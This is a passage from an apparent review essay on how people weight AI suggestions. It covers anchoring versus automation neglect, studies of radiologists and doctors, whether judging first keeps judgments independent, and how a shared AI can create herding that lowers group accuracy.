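The best weight is now 0, even though the AI's answers vary only half as much as people's. Users may well notice that an AI's answers are consistent without noticing that they are too high. If the AI also averaged 60, the best weight would be 0.8 again, because following it would not add to people's bias.

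When the correct answers are known, an experimenter can estimate the best weight to give the AI's suggestions. One group answers without seeing the suggestions, and the experimenter finds which weighted average of their answers and the suggestions comes closest to the truth. Comparing this weight with the weight a second group gives the suggestions when it sees them shows whether that group follows the AI too much or too little. It doesn't show whether they could have known better, which is the question in a dispute over the term "anchoring bias".

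### Was it anchoring bias?

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, define anchoring bias as giving an AI's prediction more weight than it would get under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They read that the AI was 85% accurate, then practised on 15 students, for whom that was true. In the next 36 trials, the researchers reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%.

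Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds per student and 67% when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence that time helps people adjust away from an anchor.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects that people are right to rely on an AI when they have heard that it is 85% accurate and have then seen it perform that well. If the experimenters deceived them about its accuracy, their errors don't show that they reasoned badly.

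Whether following the AI is a mistake depends on how accurate the person believes it is. Suppose a student's record makes someone think a pass is three times as likely as a fail, but the AI predicts a fail. If the person believes the AI is right 85% of the time, its prediction favours a fail by 85 to 15, or 5.7 to 1. This outweighs 3 to 1, so they should follow the AI, and they would do so even if they gave its prediction only two thirds of the weight it deserved. If they believe the AI is right 58% of the time, its prediction favours a fail by only 1.4 to 1, and they would have to give it more than three times its proper weight to follow it. Rastogi and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI, which doesn't show whether those who agreed gave its predictions too much weight.

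People disagree with the AI more often when they have more time, but this doesn't show whether following it is a mistake either. Someone who has 25 seconds to study a record learns more from it than someone who has 10, so they have better grounds for overruling the AI. A perfect reasoner would therefore also disagree more often with more time.

In the second experiment, 479 people did the same task, this time with three facts about each student that the AI lacked. People working alone were right 61.9% of the time and the AI about 60%. Four groups who saw the AI's predictions, under different time limits, were right between 61% and 61.9% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, those who saw its prediction were right only 36% to 44% of the time, compared with 61.8% for people working alone.

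Rastogi and colleagues attribute this loss to anchoring. Collins points out that when the AI was right, people with it did much better than people without it. To avoid any loss when the AI was wrong, people with it would have had to ignore it on exactly those trials, without knowing which ones they were.

Collins is right about the label. The second experiment assigned people to groups at random, so it clearly shows that the AI influenced them, but it doesn't show that they gave the AI more weight than their beliefs justified. Collins doesn't show that they gave it the right weight, either. Testing that would require asking participants how accurate they thought the AI was and how sure they were of their own answers.

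Collins also argues that people more often make the opposite mistake and adjust too far from an AI's answer. In an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, some people could change ten of a statistical model's forecasts. Among those who chose to use the model, these changes made the forecasts less accurate. Another group could adjust every forecast by a limited amount, and their adjustments made no difference to accuracy on average. This supports Collins's claim only modestly, because the experiment covers one task and people who chose the model may not be typical. A much larger experiment with radiologists compares the weight people gave an AI's answers with the weight they should have given them.

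### Radiologists with a more accurate AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and lab results. The AI estimated the probability of each condition from the X-ray alone. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

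Most of the radiologists read each patient only once. But 33 of them read the same 60 patients under all four combinations, in varied order and with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. This avoids a weakness of the study of pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues, in which the unaided reading always came first. Another 35 radiologists read every patient first without the AI and then with it, so some of the changes in their answers could come from looking a second time.

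The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients with a condition above those without it. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

Radiologists moved toward the more accurate AI without becoming more accurate themselves, because it helped in some cases and did harm in others. They improved when the AI confidently predicted that a condition was absent, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also got worse in cases where, without the AI, they would have been confident that the condition was absent.

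To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists update their beliefs. The model uses odds, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log[P(ill | AI, own)/P(well | AI, own)] = *b* · log[P(AI | ill)/P(AI | well)] + *d* · log[P(ill | own)/P(well | own)]

The left side is the log-odds that the radiologist reports after seeing the AI's prediction. The last term contains the log-odds they report without the AI, which reflect their own information. The middle term contains the AI's evidence, which is how much more often it gives this prediction to patients who have the condition than to those who don't. The coefficient *b* is the weight the radiologist gives to the AI's evidence, and *d* is the weight they give to their own. For a perfect reasoner, both are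 1. The weights don't have to add up to 1, as they would in an average, because two independent pieces of evidence can both count in full.

Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias if *b* is greater than *d*, and automation neglect if *b* is smaller. Their estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own. An earlier version of the paper, from November 2025, used a different machine-learning method and reported almost the same estimates, 0.26 and 0.87.

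### Underweighting an AI and still being misled

Automation neglect alone can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists' assessments worse. Someone who correctly understands what the AI adds but gives it too little weight adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough. With *d* close to 1, they should still do better than they would without the AI.

The harm comes from a second mistake, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so much of the AI's evidence is not new to the radiologist. A perfect reasoner would consider how surprising the AI's prediction is given what they have already seen. A model in which radiologists ignore this overlap fitted their answers much better than models in which they allow for it (p < 0.001).

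For example, suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and the AI gives one patient a probability of 50% because of a shadow on the X-ray. That raises the odds from 1 to 4 to even, so on its own the prediction multiplies the odds by 4. The radiologist has seen the same shadow, but also knows from the patient's notes that it is probably an old scar, and puts the probability at 10%. The AI's prediction tells them nothing new, so they should stay at 10%. With the estimated coefficients, they instead report

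0.26 × log 4 + 0.88 × log(1/9) = −1.57

which is a probability of 17%. Nearly 3 of the extra 7 points arise because *d* is below 1, and the rest come from the AI. The radiologist gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it would have deserved if it had been new. That was still too much, because none of it was new.

The AI's prediction can even lead people in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of readings, the prediction looked like evidence for one conclusion by itself but supported the opposite one when combined with what the radiologist already knew. Seeing the prediction increased the radiologists' error in these cases by 0.042, on a scale where their average error was 0.22. It also increased their error, by 0.032, in the 52% of readings where the prediction was weaker evidence than it looked, though for the same conclusion. In the remaining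 25%, the evidence was at least as strong as it looked, and their error fell by 0.095. Weighted by the number of readings, the gains and losses almost cancel, which is consistent with the average result.

Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This doesn't fit another explanation Agarwal and colleagues considered, that radiologists might raise their probabilities in response to the AI but be reluctant to lower them, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed illness.

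The evidence for automation neglect is stronger than the evidence for the second mistake. In all three models they compared, including those that allowed for overlap, *b* was at most about half of *d*. The finding about overlap depends more on the choice of model, and they had not preregistered that analysis. The estimates describe radiologists as a group, and 48% of them did improve with the AI.

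It is less clear why some people gain more than others. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data from the same 227 radiologists over a wider set of findings. On these findings, their average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy (those with better calibration) gained more from the AI. This makes sense, since people who know when they are likely to be wrong can better judge when to follow advice. But the link is modest, about half a percentage point for a typical difference in calibration, and it was not statistically significant in several of the paper's alternative analyses.

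An informative AI can do harm if people double-count evidence, even if they give the AI full weight. Suppose a doctor averages four equally reliable clues, and the AI averages two of the same four. If the doctor treats the AI's answer as two new clues, the shared clues count twice, and the variance of the doctor's error rises by 11%. If both of the AI's clues were new, the variance would fall by a third.

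Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem more generally in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, people who ignore overlap still benefit from an AI when the overlap is small. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a sufficiently capable one helps. When it is large, showing them the AI's answer is never the best option. The person should decide alone, unless the AI is good enough to decide alone instead.

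### Do people and AI do better together?

If people used AI perfectly, a person with an AI would do at least as well as either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, test this by updating their 2024 meta-analysis. The 2024 analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. In it, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

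According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination of people and AI in the 2024 data beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. If people had deferred too much, the losses would have come mainly where people were better, so the results fit Collins's view that people depart from good advice too often.

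Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right. A user overrules it in 20 cases, correcting 5 of its 10 errors but changing 15 of its right answers to wrong ones, so the pair gets 80 right. Although the user caught half of the AI's mistakes, they would have done better to copy every answer.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses in the 2024 analysis came from decision tasks, while people with AI did better at creating content. It also notes that studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain, which might have suggested that the problem was fading as AI improved.

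The 2026 update makes that less likely. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers and covers experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Removing outlying experiments reduced this gap to 0.20. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers, so some individual results may be wrong.

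This comparison is also slightly biased against the combination. Suppose a person and an AI are both truly 70% accurate, and an experiment measures each with a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the two measured scores will average about 71.7%, because picking the higher score favors upward measurement errors. A combination that is also 70% accurate would then appear about 1.7 points worse on average. This bias may explain some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

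A high rate of agreement with AI isn't in itself a sign of poor judgment. In the question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AIs got 81.7% of questions right. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and picking the best AI on the team for each question would have gotten about three quarters right. The teams did better than either, even though only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both AIs' answers.

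Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most radiology cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They calculate that many more cases would suit a radiologist and AI together if radiologists updated correctly on the AI's prediction. Their AI only classified images, and they caution that the conclusion may not hold for generative AI.

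### When nobody knows the right answer

Agarwal and colleagues could not check the radiologists' assessments against the truth, because many chest conditions have no definitive test and doctors mostly order further tests for patients they already suspect are ill. The researchers therefore asked five experienced chest specialists how likely each condition was and counted it as present when their average exceeded 50%. The main results held when the researchers lowered this threshold to 30% or left out ambiguous cases.

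A panel is a sensible benchmark if its members' errors mostly cancel out, but not if the members share a bias. In the dots example, a panel of people would average 60 when the truth is 50. If the AI also suggested 60, anyone who followed it would seem to become more accurate. A panel is therefore least useful when the AI errs in the same direction as people do.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. This drop alone doesn't show whether they had learned that the AI was reliable or had become less careful. Later events can sometimes help check whether following the AI was a mistake.

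Follow-up scans give some indication of who was right when radiologists and the AI disagreed. In some cases, a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, and the patient had another scan within 30 days. In 54% of these cases, the radiologist and the AI agreed that the second scan showed no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment could also have dissolved some of the clots. Patients who have a second scan may also differ from those who don't.

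Without an outside standard, an experimenter can still test whether the weight people give the AI is consistent with their own beliefs about accuracy. Suppose someone thinks their typical error is 10 points, the AI's is 5, and the errors are unrelated. They should give the AI a weight of 0.8. If they give it 0.3, they are making a mistake by their own standards, whether or not their beliefs are true. This test can't detect people who follow a bad AI because they wrongly believe it is good.

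Some choices have no correct answer. In the Anthropic trial, both options were defensible, so following the agent couldn't make the analysts inaccurate. It could still lead them to a choice they would reject if they knew the case for the alternative. To test this, an experimenter could let the analysts choose, show a random half of them the best arguments for the other option, and then let everyone reconsider. If many more of that half switched than of the other half, their first choices would have depended on hearing only one side. If few switched, the result would be harder to interpret, because people may be reluctant to change a choice they have already made.

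## Does judging first keep a judgment independent?

People's reluctance to change an earlier choice also makes herding harder to measure. In the judge-advisor design, their first answers supply *I*, but answering first may change how they respond to the suggestion, because they now have an answer to defend.

Suppose people who see only the dots answer 60 on average, and the AI suggests 70. Suppose also that they answer 63 if they write down their own answer before seeing the 70, and 65 if the 70 is on the screen from the start. An experiment that always asks for a first answer would find a weight of 0.3, because people move 3 of the 10 points toward the suggestion. In a hospital where the program's estimate appears together with the scan, the weight would be 0.5, and researchers couldn't detect the difference from the experiment's data.

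The error could also go the other way. Someone who has just answered 60 can see exactly how far the AI's 70 is from their own answer, while someone who sees the dots and the 70 together may pay little attention to the AI's number.

### Randomising the order

To test whether judging first keeps a judgment independent, an experimenter can randomly assign people to see the AI's suggestion first, to answer first and then see it, or to work without it, and compare their final answers. If the groups average 65, 63 and 60 respectively, seeing the suggestion raises the average answer by 5 points when it comes first and by 3 when it comes second.

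When participants judge before seeing the AI's suggestion, their first answers can stand in for those of a no-AI group, so the study needs fewer participants. But people who know that help is coming may try less hard, and checking for this requires a separate no-AI group.

People who see the AI's advice first may give only one answer, so nobody can observe them switching. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates the share who accepted the advice by comparing them with a group that had no AI. It divides the increase in agreement with the AI by the share of the no-AI group that disagreed with the AI. The method counts acceptance as zero in cases where people moved away from the AI, which can inflate the average, as clipping weights of advice can.

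A person may stick to 60 because they have made up their mind, or because a manager can see that they said 60 first. Deutsch and Gerard found that students who wrote down their own answer before hearing the others' made far fewer conforming errors, even when they were going to throw the sheet away, so private commitment can evidently be strong. To measure how much a visible record adds, an experimenter could have some people type a first answer that the computer deletes, and others submit one that their manager will see. The no-AI group would supply *I* for both.

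*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers made a first choice, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final choice. For one group, an HR evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. The paper treats concern about one's image as a barrier to using AI at work. People with that concern would have an extra reason to stick to a recorded first answer, since the record shows every change.

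### Radiologists who rarely changed their answers

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw an AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight entered a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise their own. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, and those who judged first reported 65%.

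Those who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers after seeing the AI's, about 5% of the answers that disagreed with it. These changes raised the share of flagged findings they reported from roughly 61% to 65%. If the other group would also have reported 61% unaided, the AI added 10 percentage points when it came first and 4 when it came second. In that case, an experiment that always asked for a first answer would have missed more than half of the AI's influence on people who see its answer before judging.

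The groups were small, and the 6-point difference between them is of borderline significance (one-sided p = 0.07). The flags provide stronger evidence. Findings just above and just below 60% confidence should look much alike on an X-ray, so a sudden jump in reports at 60% is probably due to the flag. The estimated jump was 24 points for radiologists who saw the AI first and 11 for those who judged first (p < 0.01). An 11-point jump seems too large for a group that changed so few answers, so the statistical model may exaggerate both jumps, but the difference between them is harder to explain that way.

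Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort. They also cite research in which people regretted reversing a decision even when the reversal improved the outcome.

People may also keep a first answer because they are confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 206 cases, across 27 participants, in which an AI disagreed with a participant's first answer. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. If half of people switched at one level of confidence, about 37% would switch at the next level up. Confidence would make people resist the AI whether they judged before or after seeing its answer, so randomising that order separates the effect of confidence from that of commitment.

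### Forced reflection

Some designers have tried having people answer first as a safeguard. A forced-reflection interface, or "cognitive forcing function", makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these in an online experiment with 199 people. One asked people for their own answer before showing the AI's, one made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and one showed it only on request. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal, and the simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

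When the AI was wrong, people chose the right ingredient 49% of the time without its help, 8% when its answer appeared immediately, and 27% with forced reflection. Forced reflection prevented nearly half of the drop in accuracy. But across all questions, accuracy was about the same with forced reflection (57%) as with immediate answers (56%). These figures imply that forced reflection lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

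The three interfaces did not differ significantly, so waiting may have helped as much as answering first. If so, the benefit came from extra thought rather than from having committed to an answer.

Later experiments have been less encouraging. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people in Spain judge the likely guilt of defendants in three mock criminal cases. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses. Among people who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right. They then had to confirm or change the AI's assessment, and only 43% were right. Whether or not they had judged the case first, most people who got this step wrong compromised on a "medium" probability of guilt rather than endorsing the AI's answer.

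People who saw the AI's assessment first were right 34% of the time when they confirmed or changed it, and 37% of the time when they then gave their own judgment. Final answers were 6 points more accurate among those who judged first (43% against 37%), but with about 75 people per group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −9 to +22 points. In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. With the AI's assessment on the screen, 31% of those who had judged first got all three of these cases right, compared with 30% of those who saw the AI first. Asking for a first answer accurately recorded what people thought, but it did little to protect their judgment from the AI's influence.

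In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Contrary to what designers had hoped, the odds of accepting its wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high among people who answered first (p = 0.001). These people changed their answers in 35% of disagreements with the AI, seven times the rate among the veterinary radiologists. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. The result is based on only four wrong predictions, though, and participants' pay did not depend on their answers.

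Expertise may explain much of the difference between these studies. Radiologists who have read X-rays for years have more reason to keep a first answer than someone guessing whether a stranger will drop out. But in the Anthropic trial, expert analysts who had already taken a side often switched when the agent argued against it.

### Doctors and writers with a language model

Language models can explain and discuss their answers, which may make people more willing to revise their own. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group wrote down their own answers, pasted them into the chat with the case, and could revise them after reading the AI's response.

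Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI first and 82% when they saw it after answering on their own. The second group's initial answers, used as the no-AI baseline, scored 75%. The 3-point difference between the orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2 to 8). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). The AI alone averaged 87%, so doctors who kept their first answer often passed up a better one.

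These doctors revised much more than the veterinary radiologists did. When they judged a case before using the AI, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 of nearly 150 cases and fell in 12. Some of these changes could come from taking a second look, since there was no comparison group that revised without the AI.

GPT-4 was also told in the trial to analyse each case independently, but when it went second it could read the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% of the time when the AI did. Having the doctor judge first can therefore keep the doctor's answer independent while making the AI's less so. A simple remedy is to have the AI record its answer before it receives the doctor's.

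In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested the order on a longer task. They asked 393 people to read seven documents about polluted water and write an essay on whether a city should accept the polluter's settlement offer. Each person had 10 or 30 minutes, and had access to a chatbot during the first third of that time, throughout, during the last third, or never. The table shows their average essay scores, which mainly count valid arguments.

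| Access to the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who could use the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, people who began alone had higher scores, but no two groups differed significantly. The evidence that the best order depends on the time available (p < 0.001 for the interaction) is stronger than the evidence that working alone first is better with 30 minutes.

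We can also measure independence by counting the arguments people made that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. Having 30 minutes instead of 10 added 1.8 such arguments for people who got the chatbot at the end, but only 0.3 for those who had it at the start. With 30 minutes, the chatbot's replies contained an average of 4.2 valid arguments for early users and 3.7 for late ones, so the gap isn't simply because early users had seen many more of its arguments.

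Using the chatbot late also made essays more balanced. When people had 30 minutes, the number of arguments for the offer and the number against it differed by an average of 3.4 among late users and 4.4 among people who never had the chatbot. Some late users first wrote only arguments against the offer, then added some in favour.

### When each order wins

In most of these experiments, judging first made people less likely to take up the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Suppose that seeing the AI first raises accuracy by *g* points when the AI is right and lowers it by *h* points when the AI is wrong. Seeing it first then gives higher average accuracy if the AI is right more often than

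*h*/(*g* + *h*)

Fogliato and colleagues measured radiologists' accuracy on the findings they were expected to agree about most. When the AI was right, accuracy was 96% with the AI first and 94% with it second. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 62% with it first and 66% with it second. The break-even point is therefore 4/(2 + 4), or 67%. Their AI was right on 94% of all findings, so showing it first was probably slightly better. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, *g* was about 5 and *h* about 19, which gives a break-even point of 79%. Their AI was right 75% of the time, so the two approaches were about even. These figures are rough, especially for the radiologists, where the differences are about as large as their margins of error.

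Showing the AI's suggestion first therefore makes sense when the AI is much more accurate than its users or when time is short. Judging first makes more sense when the AI often fails on cases that people get right, or when an organisation needs to know what its staff think without the AI. If some errors are much worse than others, *g* and *h* should measure harm rather than accuracy.

An organisation can also collect independent answers from the person and the AI and combine them with a formula. *Beyond AI advice* reports that this can improve accuracy. The person never has to decide how far to move toward the AI's answer, so neither commitment to a first answer nor herding affects the result. This approach works better for numbers and yes-or-no answers than for essays.

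### Waiting between two readings

One can also measure *I* without asking for it just before the suggestion, by having the same person judge each case twice, once with the AI and once without, with a washout period of weeks in between. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in skill between people. Agarwal and colleagues did this with some of their radiologists, varying the order.

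A washout fails if people remember the case. Suppose people give the AI's suggestion a true weight of 0.4, but recognise a quarter of the cases and repeat their earlier answers. The two readings of those cases are identical, so the measured weight falls to 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. Varying the order doesn't help, because someone who first read the case with the AI will repeat the aided answer when working alone. The experimenter can check for this by mixing in new cases and asking people which ones they recognise, or by comparing first readings from different people with and without the AI, since memory can't affect a first reading.

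Even people who have forgotten every case may still have picked up the AI's bias, as people did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment. Suppose people who would have answered 60 before using the AI now answer 62 alone and 65 with it. Comparing the two current answers gives an effect of 3 points, although the AI has raised their answers by 5. First answers in the judge-advisor design have the same problem. They are independent of the suggestion that follows, but earlier suggestions can still influence them.

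Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use. They propose giving some people the AI throughout, giving others no AI, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. Comparing people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it shows how much past use has changed unaided judgment. This design needs more participants than a washout, but it doesn't depend on a few weeks' break returning people to the way they judged before.

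## Can herding be detected without an experiment?

Most organisations that give their staff an AI never run an experiment on them. They have records of what the AI suggested and what people answered, and sometimes of what turned out to be true. Herding can still matter a great deal to them, because it can make the group less accurate even when it makes every person in it more accurate.

### What herding does to a group

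Suppose 100 people each estimate the percentage of red dots on a screen. Their estimates are right on average, with a typical error of 10 points, and their errors are unrelated. Averaging the answers cancels most of the errors, so the average is typically off by 10/√100, or 1 point.

Now suppose everyone sees an estimate from the same AI, which has a typical error of 8 points, and gives it a weight of 0.3. One person's error becomes

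√(0.7² × 10² + 0.3² × 8²) = √(49 + 5.76) = 7.4

and the error of the group's average becomes

√(49/100 + 5.76) = 2.5

Averaging over 100 people shrinks the 49 to 0.49 but leaves the 5.76 unchanged, because everyone shares the same error from the AI. The group's average is only as accurate as that of 16 people working without AI.

The group also looks more reliable than it is. The spread of answers falls from 10 points to 7, so someone judging the average's accuracy by how closely people agree would expect it to be off by 0.7 points, but it is off by 2.5.

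The table shows how the result depends on the AI and on any bias that people share.

| Situation | One person's error | Error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 1.0 |
| Everyone gives one AI a weight of 0.3 | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| Everyone gives one AI a weight of 0.61 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Each person gives a different AI a weight of 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| People share a bias of 5, no AI | 11.2 | 5.1 |
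| People share a bias of 5, one unbiased AI, weight of 0.3 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| People and the AI share a bias of 5, weight of 0.3 | 8.9 | 5.6 |

A weight of 0.61 on the AI's suggestion makes a person's own answer as accurate as possible. If everyone uses that weight, the group's error nearly doubles again, to 4.9. The same weight can therefore be too low for individual accuracy and too high for group accuracy, so whether people follow the AI too much depends on whether anyone will average their judgments.

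The harm comes from everyone using the same AI. With 100 different AIs whose errors are unrelated, the group would do better than it did without AI. Real AI systems are trained on similar data, though, so consulting several would probably remove only part of the shared error.

An unbiased AI helps a group that shares a bias, because averaging can't remove a bias that everybody has. If the AI has the same bias, the group's average gets less accurate. But each person's error still falls (from 11.2 to 8.9), so people who check only their own results wouldn't notice that the group got worse.

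### Following people who followed the AI

People also see each other's answers, so an information cascade can spread an AI's error further. Someone who sees four colleagues agree may not know that all four asked the same program. If the program is right 80% of the time, its answer favours one option by 4 to 1. The odds are still 4 to 1 if four colleagues copied that answer, whereas they would be 256 to 1 if four people who are each right 80% of the time had reached it independently.

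In laboratory cascades, people are often too reluctant to follow others. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments in which people had a private clue and saw what others had chosen. The average player went against their own clue only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds would have justified doing so. When following others was the better choice, players did so less than half the time.

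However, people can also follow others too readily when several of them agree. In an experiment in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018), seven people guessed in turn which of two options was right, each with a private clue that was right two thirds of the time. Other participants saw these guesses and had their own clues, which were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time.

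A run of identical guesses held at most as much information as two private clues, because later players were partly copying earlier ones. Two clues that are each right two thirds of the time give odds of 2 × 2, or 4 to 1. A clue that is right 86% of the time gives odds of 6 to 1, so people who had one should always have trusted it. One option was slightly more likely from the start, but not by enough to change this. Yet the average participant with such a clue followed the majority once the guesses against it outnumbered those for it by four or more. People with these strong clues would have done better without seeing anyone else's guess.

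People with the weakest clues made the opposite mistake and gave their clues too much weight. Participants were divided almost equally among those who learned well from others, those who conformed too much and those who conformed too little.

March and Ziegelmeyer then ran a version in which the public guesses came from computers that participants knew were guessing rationally. In that version, 44% of participants conformed too much, compared with 34% when the guesses came from other people. The computers followed a fixed rule and were not modern AI, but the comparison suggests that people may be especially likely to overcount agreement when they think each source reasons well, even if the sources are repeating each other.

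### The overshoot test

An organisation might notice that its forecasters have disagreed less since they got an AI. This is weak evidence of herding, because people who have the same information also agree more. If the organisation later learns the true outcomes, it can use them to look for a more specific sign of herding.

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, developed a test of this kind for financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings and can see the average of other analysts' forecasts (the consensus). To test for herding toward an AI, a researcher replaces the consensus with the AI's figure.

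The test starts from what an unbiased forecast should look like. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2009) gives the original definition, in which an unbiased forecast is the analyst's own best guess based on everything they know. Such a forecast should be too high half the time and too low the other half. This should also hold among forecasts above the AI's figure, because the forecaster knew that figure and should already have taken it into account.

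Suppose a forecaster thinks a company's earnings per share are equally likely to be above or below 60 cents. The AI's forecast is 40 cents, so the forecaster publishes 54 cents to be closer to it. If the outcome is normally distributed around 60 cents with a standard deviation of 10 cents, it will fall below 54 cents only 27% of the time. Forecasters who move their forecasts toward the AI's will therefore overshoot less than half the time when they forecast above it, and undershoot less than half the time when they forecast below it.

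The researcher calculates two shares:

- Of the forecasts above the AI's figure, how many were higher than the outcome?
- Of the forecasts below the AI's figure, how many were lower than the outcome?

The test statistic is the average of the two. A value below one half indicates herding, and a value above one half indicates anti-herding, meaning forecasters publish figures further from the AI's than their own evidence justifies.

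If the shares are 40% and 45%, the average is 42.5%. If the same forecasters are also too optimistic, or a recession lowers everyone's earnings after the forecasts are published, more forecasts will be too high and fewer too low, so the shares might be 55% and 30%. The average is still 42.5%, because one share rose by 15 points and the other fell by 15, whereas the 55% alone would suggest anti-herding.

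The number of forecasts needed is moderate. If nobody herds, the standard error of the average is at most

¼ × √(1/number above + 1/number below)

With 200 forecasts on each side, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so an average of 42.5% would be three standard errors below 50%. With 50 on each side, the standard error is 5 points, and the same average could easily be due to chance.

The offsetting works less well when the shared error is very large. If people and the AI both overestimate so badly that every forecast is too high, the shares are 100% and 0%, and their average is 50% however much people herd. This is a serious weakness when people already err in the AI's direction. Even when the test works, it removes the shared error, so it can't measure how much of that error came from the AI.

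The test also assumes that the forecasts don't affect the outcome. Naujoks and colleagues mention that the result may be biased if companies adjust their reported earnings to match analysts' expectations. If outcomes moved toward the AI's figure, forecasts above that figure would be too high more often, which could hide herding.

### Only excess weight counts

The overshoot test detects only movement toward an AI's answer beyond what the forecaster's evidence justifies. It can't detect herding in the broad sense, which is moving toward an answer because an AI gave it.

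Suppose a person's typical error is 10 points and the AI's is 5. If their errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve, the best weight to give the AI is 0.8. The table shows the test result for people who give the AI different weights, assuming they have no other information.

| Weight on the AI | Average of the two shares | What the test indicates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | Anti-herding |
| 0.3 | 79% | Anti-herding |
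| 0.6 | 65% | Anti-herding |
| 0.8 | 50% | Neither |
| 0.9 | 42% | Herding |

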